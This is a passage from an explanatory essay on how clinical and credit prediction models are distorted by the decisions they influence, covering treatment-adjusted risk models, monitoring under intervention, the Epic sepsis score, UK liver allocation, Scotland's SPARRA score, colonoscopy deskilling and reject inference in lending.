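Van Amsterdam and van Geloven recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment option. An obvious way to build one can fail, as the earlier example of frail patients showed. This method adds the treatment to an ordinary model's inputs, then compares the predictions with the treatment switched on and off. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows it failing with the records of 4 million British patients.

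One example is Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The ordinary model estimates her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 15.32% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% with them. Doctors tend to prescribe these drugs to people whose risk is higher than the recorded features show, so a prescription predicts higher risk in the model even though the drugs do not raise it.

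Adding the treatment to a model can also make monitoring harder. Ansari and colleagues point out that such a model predicts higher risk for treated patients while the treatment lowers their actual risk, which widens the gap between the two.

A common solution is to replace the model's learned weight for the drug with the effect measured in randomised trials. This gives Jane sensible figures at her first visit. But if she starts the drug and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the model counts the benefit twice, once for the drug and again for the lower blood pressure. The remedy is to keep entering her blood pressure from before treatment.

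| Model | First visit, without drug | First visit, with drug | Three months later, without drug | Three months later, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effect learned from records | 15.32% | 17.68% | – | – |
| Drug effect taken from trials | 17.25% | 12.79% | 14.96% | 11.05% |
| The same, with blood pressure from before treatment | 17.54% | 13.01% | 17.54% | 13.01% |

This becomes impractical when patients may also take statins, change their diet or exercise more. Sperrin and colleagues propose a two-component model for such cases. The first is an ordinary prediction model, which gives the risk at the first visit if the patient's current treatment continues. The second adjusts this risk for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, using published estimates of their effects. Each extra point of blood pressure raises the rate of disease by 2.5%, so a fall of 20 points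 divides the rate by about 1.6. This lowers Jane's ten-year risk from 16.88% to 10.74%. Statins alone would lower it to 12.64%.

The two-component model's predictions differed from the observed risks by 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 for a single model with the same treatment effects fixed inside it. But the test needed counterfactual outcomes, which the researchers constructed using the treatment effects they had already built into the model. The test therefore assumes that those effects are right.

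The model also looked miscalibrated under a more independent check, which keeps only the patients who stayed on a given treatment plan and reweights them to represent everyone. This check was unreliable as well, because it depended heavily on a few patients and reversed the direction of some treatment effects. Neither test settles whether the predictions under treatment are correct.

The approach also assumes that researchers know how each treatment works, and that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit however a patient achieves it. These assumptions are reasonable for heart disease, where decades of trials have measured the effects, but harder to justify for the asthmatic pneumonia patients, for whom such a trial would be unethical.

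### Measuring accuracy in a trial

Researchers can use an existing randomized trial of a treatment to test how well a model predicts untreated risk. The control group gives an unbiased answer because its members were assigned at random and did not receive the treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, look for a way to use the treated group too, since trials are expensive and often small.

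Comparing models by the simple average of their AUCs in the two groups can lead to choosing the wrong one. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. Half its patients live alone and, independently, half have heart failure. Without a follow-up phone call, 20% of patients with neither characteristic return. Living alone adds 20 percentage points to the risk, and heart failure adds 15. A call removes the extra risk from living alone and has no other effect.

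| Model ranks patients by | AUC, no call | AUC, with call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Heart failure | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The heart-failure model has the better average, but the other model better predicts who would return without a call. The other model is also more useful because it identifies the patients whom a call would help, which is why its AUC falls to 0.50 in the treated group.

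Chen and colleagues correct the bias by weighting the treated patients to resemble the people who would, or would not, have had the outcome if untreated. They calculate the weights in two ways, from estimates of each patient's untreated risk and from estimates of the treatment's effect, and average the results. In their experiments, selecting the better model this way was more reliable than using the control group alone.

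The correction is unbiased only if both sets of estimates are. It also requires a trial, and many hospitals could not use ordinary records instead. They often assign help by a fixed cut-off on a risk score, so the scores of patients who received help don't overlap with the scores of those who didn't.

### Correcting the accuracy figures

Hospitals need to know whether a deployed model is getting worse, but this is hard to measure without a trial. Ansari and colleagues showed this with a real model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. They altered its data to simulate doctors treating more of the patients with alerts, and treating them more successfully. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. It can fall that far below 0.5 because, in the extreme case, every patient with an alert recovers and only patients the model rated as lower-risk deteriorate.

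Feng et al., in *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity*, offer a statistical test for whether a deployed model's performance has changed. The test is valid if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are comparable, or if the bias from any differences between them stays constant over time. Ansari and colleagues wanted to estimate the performance itself by working out how many bad outcomes the model had prevented and adding them back.

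Let D be the bad outcome and A an alert. The model's causal effect, CE, is the change it has caused in the overall rate of D, which is negative if it has prevented bad outcomes. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that prove correct. The corrected figures are

PPV = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

Sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no A) · P(no A) / [P(D) − CE]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have alerts. Without the model, 100 of these 200 would deteriorate, along with 50 of the other 800. The true PPV is therefore 50%, and the true sensitivity is 100 out of 150, or 67%. Doctors treat all 200 patients with alerts, which lowers the patients' risk from 50% to 20%, so 40 of them deteriorate. In the hospital's records, the PPV is 20% and the sensitivity is 40 out of 90, or 44%.

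To correct these figures, the hospital multiplies the treatment's effect (−30 points) by the extra share of patients treated (20%), which gives a CE of −6 points. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.06/0.20 = 50%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.05/0.15 = 67%. Both are the correct values.

The result depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the hospital thought the treatment lowered risk by 20 points instead of 30, the corrected PPV would be 40%. Such errors matter less when the model cannot increase the amount of treatment. If an intensive-care unit is always full, alerts change who gets a bed but not how many people do, and the errors before and after deployment roughly cancel.

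Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new source of information also led doctors to treat more patients.

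Both findings depend partly on the simulation's settings. The simulated treatment cut the typical patient's odds of a bad outcome by a factor of about 1,000, so the uncorrected errors are probably larger than most hospitals would see. The simulation also included information that only the clinicians had, but that information had no effect on whom they treated. Real doctors do use such information, and the simulation did not test how well the correction works when they do.

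## What happened to deployed clinical models

The simulations depend on assumptions about how doctors respond to a model. Evidence from hospitals that have used models for years doesn't depend on those assumptions, but most of it comes from observing one system over time, so it often fits several explanations. Four cases are relevant: an American sepsis warning score, the British algorithm for offering donor livers, a Scottish score for emergency admissions, and an AI tool that helped Polish doctors find growths in the bowel.

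### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, plays a part in about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Its early symptoms are vague, and hospitals long relied on doctors to suspect it and order a blood culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, released a score meant to give an earlier warning.

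The first version was a logistic regression that Epic fitted to pooled records from three health organisations. It gives every hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen, but they still decide what to do.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the score missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

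Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy to two choices Epic made about its training data, not to a miscalculation. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it.

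### How a doctor's orders give the answer away

The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. Signs of that suspicion alone can give a model a high AUC. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A score that is 1 after a culture order and 0 otherwise has an AUC of 0.85, although it contains no medical knowledge. Before anyone orders a culture, every patient scores 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

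Such a score would waste doctors' time but do no other harm if it were used alongside them. But if the hospital told doctors to wait for an alert before ordering cultures, they would not order any, and the score would never produce an alert.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the Epic score's accuracy came from this source. They calculated the score's performance three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and discarded more of the later scores each time. The relevant orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests.

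| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An ordinary validation would use the middle row, which counts only predictions made before sepsis officially began. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already placed a relevant order by then. Without the scores that followed those orders, the model did no better than chance. Blood culture orders mattered most. The AUC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)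 that the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

Reliance on orders explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting earlier is also harder because the record contains less. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when the first relevant order came, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, age and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that more than half of the Epic score's fall would have happened without any reliance on orders.

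The method may explain some of the rest. The researchers represented each stay by its highest score so far. Sepsis patients typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, so the other patients had more time to reach a high score by chance. Using whole stays may bias the results in the opposite direction, because sepsis patients stayed about three times as long as the others.

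Even so, a warning that comes after the doctor has acted has little value, whatever the cause. The problem also occurred outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median warning time in two Houston emergency departments was zero minutes.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a standard research definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and lets each health system retrain it on local records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. Three evaluations from 2026 give a much better picture of the new version's accuracy, though they differ on how useful it is.

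*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just switched to the updated model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) reports a silent run of the same model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) reports another silent run, without local retraining, on 31,951 visits to three other hospitals.

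| Evaluation | Alerts shown to staff? | AUC, one score per visit | AUC before clinicians acted | AUC, every prediction counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75–0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | No | 0.89 | 0.75 (before a lactate order) | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | – | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

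The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders. Wong and colleagues found only a small loss in performance when they excluded scores generated after the first sign of clinical suspicion. In Boston, excluding scores generated after a blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but excluding those generated after a lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The lactate exclusion also raised a measure of precision that depends on how common sepsis is, so the mix of visits probably changed too, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to lactate orders alone.

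Easy cases also raise these figures. Kamran and colleagues studied admitted patients, but 68% of the visits that Dutta and colleagues counted were by emergency patients who went home. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and the model can easily rank them as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions more fairly by calculating both scores for the same patients. The old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. But only the new version was sending alerts, which may have biased the comparison in its favor. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders for someone with failing organs can create the case it predicted.

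Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy. They think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch. This is limited evidence, since the hospitals were already using the old version's alerts and the earlier rates may contain the same effect. The silent evaluations are better evidence because nobody saw those scores, and the AUC per visit was still 0.86 and 0.89.

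Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently too, but the hospitals depended on a sepsis model for patient care. Even where doctors still made every decision, the practice from before the model was no longer available for comparison.

The sepsis definition causes another problem that better modelling cannot fix. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, and who never received cultures and antibiotics, do not appear in the records as sepsis cases, although an early warning could help them most. This is a problem of selective labels, because doctors' suspicion determines which cases the data contain. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis doctors missed, the evaluation counts a false alarm, and retraining teaches the model not to flag similar patients.

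Most alerts are still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, hospitals in the four-system study would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues counted 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the usual practice of judging a visit by its highest score overstates a model's performance, because it ignores false alarms that sepsis patients trigger long before they become ill, and because patients without sepsis leave sooner and have less time to trigger one. When they simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as busy wards often do, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one.

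Accuracy at any of these levels leaves open whether patients do better, which is a question for the randomised trials of sepsis alerts.

### Offering donor livers

Britain's liver score comes closer to replacing a human decision. Until 2018, the transplant service offered each donor liver to a transplant centre by geographical zone, and the centre chose the patient based on estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Since March 2018, an algorithm has ranked most patients on a single national list. Centres can still decline a liver, but they no longer choose which of their patients comes first.

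The algorithm combines two survival models, both based on the national transplant registry. One predicts how long a patient will live on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other how long the patient will live after one. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two predictions over the next five years, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

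Before the launch, the developers used a separate group of registered patients to simulate who would have received each liver. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most life-years in this comparison. The simulation had to estimate what would have happened to patients who received a liver only in the simulation, and to those who received one only in reality. Testing on patients who were new to the models did not avoid this problem, because their outcomes under a different allocation were also unobserved.

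Some of the promised benefits appeared. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Allocation also shifted from younger patients to older ones. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, drawing on a BBC report, says that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues go further in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, saying that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are.

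One explanation is that the score counts only the next five years, so it ignores most of what a young person gains from a transplant. In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 4.3 with. The benefits are 1.9 and 3.3 years, so the older patient gets the liver. Over 20 years, the younger patient might gain 12 years and the older one 8, which would reverse the ranking even if every five-year prediction were accurate. Choosing the five-year cut-off was therefore a decision about whose years to count. Narayanan and colleagues argue more generally that seemingly minor technical decisions like this can determine who lives.

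The other explanation is that the waiting-list model learned from years in which transplant centres chose patients by need. Suppose 20 of 100 young patients deteriorate quickly and would die without a transplant, and that their doctors notice and get livers for 15 of them. Those 15 leave the waiting list alive. If the analyst drops them from the data, the remaining records show 5 deaths among 85 patients, or 6%, when the true risk without a transplant is 20%. Because doctors used to prioritise these patients, the model underestimates the risk to young patients and gives them low priority.

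This is the asthma problem again. Statistical methods can correct it, but only if the registry records whatever made the doctors act. It is unclear how much of the age difference comes from this bias and how much from the five-year limit. Older people with liver disease may also die sooner without a transplant, in which case part of the shift is what the scheme was supposed to achieve.

Critics made a similar complaint about liver cancer, objecting that a diagnosis could raise a patient's predicted survival without a transplant and so lower the patient's priority. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) questioned the score's results in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. If the prediction came from the records, selection could explain it. Centres accepted people with liver cancer only while their tumours were small and took them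 off the list if the tumours grew too much, so the cancer patients who remained were the ones doing well. The size of this effect would depend on how the model treated people who left the list because they had become too ill.

The official justification for the scheme is its effect on the whole list. British policy was to judge any national scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list, so that deaths while waiting count as much as deaths after surgery. By that standard, fewer deaths on the list are a success even if some groups wait longer. But an average across the list does not show whether the score has underestimated how dangerous waiting is for a young patient.

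In a paper, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, examined what would happen if it re-estimated the score's parameters. The original score used old reference points, comparing patients without cancer to a 51-year-old man who joined the list in 2006, and those with cancer to a 57-year-old man who joined in 2009. NHS Blood and Transplant tested other baseline years and found that the trends over time were inconsistent, both within and between the two groups.

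Newer records would update the survival estimates. They might also correct the bias against the young, because young patients who deteriorate are now more likely to stay on the list without a transplant, and their deaths enter the data. But if the new score then gave young patients priority, the next set of records would hide the risk again, as in the invented hospital.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

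A Scottish team tried to prevent this kind of reversal when replacing an existing score. The score, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), estimates each person's chance of an emergency admission in the coming year. General practitioners use it to help decide which of their patients need extra attention to keep them out of hospital.

*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from the health records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Throughout those years, doctors were receiving scores from version 3. James Liley had analysed this situation three years earlier, in which a new score underestimates the risk of people whom the old one helped to protect.

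The team responded by giving doctors the higher of the two scores. Suppose version 3 puts a woman's risk at 40%, and version 4 puts it at 25% because doctors arranged regular visits for people like her. Her doctor still sees 40%, and the visits continue.

Using the higher of the two scores means doctors see too many high scores. Version 4 gives some people a lower score because it is the better model, and the rule discards that improvement. Chance errors also push the result upwards. If each score is equally likely to be five points too high or five points too low, independently of the other, the higher of the two will be 2.5 points too high on average. The developers accepted some loss of calibration because they thought underestimating a patient's risk was the greater danger. That is reasonable when a high score leads to extra care, but it would be a poor choice if a high score led to a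 risky treatment.

The rule also does not recover the risk that people would face with no score at all. Version 3 had predecessors too, so its training data may already have contained the effects of doctors acting on earlier scores. A holdout set would have measured those effects directly, but it would have required withholding an established national service from some patients.

Version 4 ranked people more accurately than version 3 and was better calibrated. Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because every admission that doctors prevented after a warning from version 3 counts as an error by version 3. Nobody has measured how many admissions were prevented this way. If general practitioners seldom acted on the scores, then the scores barely affected the training data, and the precaution reduced accuracy somewhat for little benefit.

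### Polish endoscopists after AI

Holdout sets and silent trials both assume that doctors without the model will practise as they did before it arrived. A study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some reason to doubt this.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the same doctors worked with the tool on some dates and without it on others.

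*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period and method | Examinations | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
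|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, no AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived, no AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the tool arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. They think doctors who get used to the tool become less attentive or less practised at searching by themselves.

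The main weakness is the before-and-after design, which had no comparison group of centres without the tool. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths whether or not AI had affected their skills. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

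The bottom row of the table supports that objection. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before they had the tool. Loss of skill could explain this only if the decline was large enough to outweigh the tool's help. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would lower both later figures without any loss of skill. The comparison between the two later rows is more trustworthy, because the date determined who got AI, but it shows only that doctors did somewhat better with the tool than without it.

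Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. Reduced attention seems a more plausible explanation, and their attention might recover quickly if the tool were removed. The study did not follow them long enough to find out.

If the effect is real, switching off a model does not restore the historical policy. Doctors at the Polish centres would resume work at 22.4%, not 28.4%, at least for a while. A hospital that compared its model with those doctors would overestimate the model's benefit, and a holdout set would record outcomes from weaker usual care than the model had replaced. These doctors had kept examining patients themselves, with and without help. An organisation that had given the whole task to a model for several years could expect a larger loss, though its size can't be estimated from these centres.

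### Poor transfer, drift and deployment

A model that performs poorly after deployment may have been wrong for that hospital from the start or become outdated, or its use may have changed the outcomes it predicts. The sepsis score's history shows signs of all three, and the AUC alone does not distinguish them.

There is good evidence that these models transfer poorly between hospitals. Epic did not use Michigan's records to develop its sepsis model, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. In the 2026 evaluation of the new version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, although each had retrained the model on its own patients. Besides their patients,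 hospitals also differ in how soon their doctors order cultures and lactate tests, so moving a model between hospitals also changes the historical policy it operates under.

The pandemic caused ordinary drift by changing who was in the hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The alerts may have been no less accurate than before. More than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts could have been correct even though there were too many for staff to handle.

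The evidence for a deployment effect on the first version is weak. The 2021 validation excluded stays in which an alert could have reached staff and found an AUC of 0.63. Kamran and colleagues included those stays and found an AUC of 0.62. If successful treatment had made the score look less accurate than it was, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggested it might, excluding those stays should have raised the AUC noticeably.

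Few deployed models have even this much evidence. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a risk score used across the American veterans' health system and tracked changes in the score's inputs, such as how often patients used care. It did not measure how changes in care had altered the relationship between those inputs and patients' outcomes, where an effect of the score itself would appear. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline that both the four-system and the Boston sepsis evaluations followed, does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance.

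Monitoring patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy also produces ambiguous results. Ansari and colleagues point out that if outcomes don't improve, the model may be inaccurate, clinicians may not trust it, or there may be no effective treatment to give. If outcomes do improve, the cause may be the season or a change in care unrelated to the model.

Their analysis does suggest one partial test. If a model affects care only through its alerts, it cannot change what happens to patients who never trigger one. Suppose 5% of those patients deteriorated before deployment and 8% do so afterwards. The alerts did not cause that rise, so drift is the more likely explanation. If the figure stays at 5% while the share of correct alerts falls from 50% to 20%, successful treatment becomes a more plausible explanation for the fall, although a change confined to high-risk patients would produce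 the same numbers. The test fails if staff check patients less often because no alert has fired. It also fails once the model makes every decision, because then every score affects what happens to the patient.

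## What happened to credit models

Lenders find out whether an applicant will repay only if they make the loan. Their records therefore lack repayment outcomes for the applicants turned down by the people who used to make lending decisions. Most medical records don't have this gap, because hospitals usually find out whether a patient lived or died, whatever the doctors decided.

### How a weak file can look safe

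Suppose 2,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Half have strong files, with a steady income and a long credit history, and half have weak ones. The loan officers accept everyone with a strong file. They accept someone with a weak file only if they know something reassuring that isn't on the form, for example that a local employer is about to give the applicant a permanent job. They know something like this about 200 of the 1,000 applicants with weak files, and they refuse the other 800.

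| File | Applicants | Accepted by loan officers | Default rate in the bank's records | Default rate if the bank accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Weak | 1,000 | 200 | 4% | 24.8% |

The last figure is so high because 30% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The bank has no repayment records for them, so a model trained on its loans predicts slightly fewer defaults for weak files than for strong ones. If the bank replaces its loan officers with the rule "lend if the predicted default rate is below 6%", it accepts all 2,000 applicants. Defaults rise from 58 on 1,200 loans to 298 on 2,000, or from 4.8% to 14.9%.

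This is the problem of selective labels. The result resembles the asthma rule but has a different cause. Intensive care lowered asthmatic patients' risk of dying, whereas the loan officers only chose whose repayment the bank would observe, without making anyone more likely to repay.

Retraining corrects this mistake but introduces the opposite one. After a year or two of losses, a refitted model estimates a 24.8% default rate for weak files, and the bank refuses all of them, including the 200 whom the loan officers would have accepted. The losses showed the bank that it was lending to too many people, but it may never find out that it is now turning away good customers, because its new records contain no weak files.

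### Guessing how refused applicants would have done

Credit analysts have several ways to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, known together as reject inference. One method, extrapolation, uses the model of accepted applicants to label each refused applicant as a likely repayer or a likely defaulter, then fits a new model to all applicants. At the invented bank, the first model gives every weak file a 4% risk of default. Extrapolation would therefore label all 800 refused applicants as likely repayers, although 240 of them would have defaulted.

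Another method, re-weighting (or augmentation), uses accepted applicants to represent refused ones who had a similar chance of acceptance. The bank accepted one weak file in five, so each accepted weak file counts five times. The estimated default rate for weak files is still 4%.

Both methods assume that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded features default at the same rate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when this is reasonable. If a lender always follows the same scoring model, acceptance depends only on the model's inputs, and statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". The assumption fails if staff overrule the model for reasons not recorded in the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. It can also fail if new privacy rules stop a lender from using a feature that its old model relied on.

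A lender can't test the assumption on its own records, because the test would need the refused applicants' repayments. A method called parcelling lets the lender assume that refused applicants are riskier, but the lender has to choose how much riskier. The right factor at the invented bank is 7.5, which the bank can't work out from its records. If it guessed 2, it would put weak files at 7.2%, which is much too low but still above the 6% limit, so the bank would at least not lend to all of them.

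When a fixed scoring model replaces loan officers, later gaps in the data are easier to understand because soft information no longer affects who gets a loan. But the first model has to learn from the loan officers' records, where soft information did affect approvals and the gaps are harder to understand. A fixed cut-off also leaves no outcomes for applicants who score below it, so even when soft information plays no part, the lender has to extrapolate from applicants above the cut-off to people unlike any of them.

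### Studies with the missing outcomes

A few researchers have had data on people whom a lender would normally refuse. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004) used 12,208 credit applications from 1997. The lender had set aside its scoring rules for this group but recorded which applicants would have been refused under them, about a third of the total. An account counted as bad if the lender sent it for debt recovery within 12 months.

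Crook and Banasik trained one model on the applicants the lender would have accepted, a second on those same applicants after re-weighting, and a third on all applicants.

| Model trained on | AUC when tested on applicants the lender would accept | AUC when tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants | 0.7932 | 0.7818 |
| Accepted applicants, re-weighted | 0.7875 | 0.7765 |
| All applicants | – | 0.7837 |

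Knowing how every refused applicant would have behaved raised the AUC by only 0.002, so reject inference could add almost nothing. Re-weighting lowered the AUC slightly. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) similarly reports modest scope for improvement on this sample and evidence that augmentation made predictions worse.

The missing outcomes had a worse effect on the lender's estimate of its model's accuracy. The ordinary model classified 76% of accepted applicants correctly, but only 71% of all applicants.

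Crook and Banasik's result applies to one scoring model replacing another, so it doesn't show that selective labels hardly matter in general. The lender's normal decisions came from an older statistical model with no overrides by staff, so soft information played no part in choosing who was accepted. Crook and Banasik also had almost all the variables available to that model's builders. At the invented bank, where loan officers had used soft information, a model trained on accepted applicants has an AUC of 0.30 on the whole population, while one trained on everybody has 0.70.

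In a 2024 study, Kozodoi and colleagues had a similar advantage with more recent microloans, because the lender had approved some applications at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi 2019) had reported that a new form of reject inference beat the older ones. The 2024 study improved the method further by adding labels for only some of the refused applicants, but concluded that reject inference is difficult and has modest potential. It also found that testing such methods on previously accepted customers, as most earlier studies had done, gives misleading results.

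Better evaluation helped more than better training. Kozodoi and colleagues start with a prior estimate of each refused applicant's risk, repeatedly draw possible outcomes from it, and average the model's performance over the draws. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8% in their experiments. The lender still has to supply the prior estimates, and if the invented bank started from 4%, the procedure would not correct the error.

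Collecting real outcomes avoids that difficulty. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases by Ash and Meester, who looked up how refused applicants had performed on credit from other suppliers. Their estimates of how many applicants were bad risks came much closer to the truth than estimates from accepted cases alone. This method works only for applicants whom another lender accepted, and that lender may have had its own soft information.

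Approving a few refused applicants at random avoids this flaw. If the invented bank had lent to 100 of the 800, about 30 would have defaulted. With a margin of error of about nine percentage points, that result would easily rule out a default rate of 4%. The experiment would have led to about 30 defaults, compared with the 240 extra defaults caused by the new rule.

### Subprime lenders and soft information

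*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) is the best-known study of a credit model that failed after human decisions changed. It examines American subprime mortgages, which went mainly to people with recent credit problems. The lenders did not hand their decisions to a model, but the paper argues that they stopped collecting soft information because they no longer benefited from it.

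The reason was securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans and investors receive the repayments. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues model a lender that sees a borrower's credit score and other documents for free. It can also pay to learn more, for instance by having a loan officer find out whether the borrower's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. If the lender keeps the loan, the extra information is worth the cost for borderline borrowers. If it expects to sell the loan, it gains nothing from paying for that information, because investors can't verify what the loan officer found and will pay the same for any loan with the same documents and interest rate.

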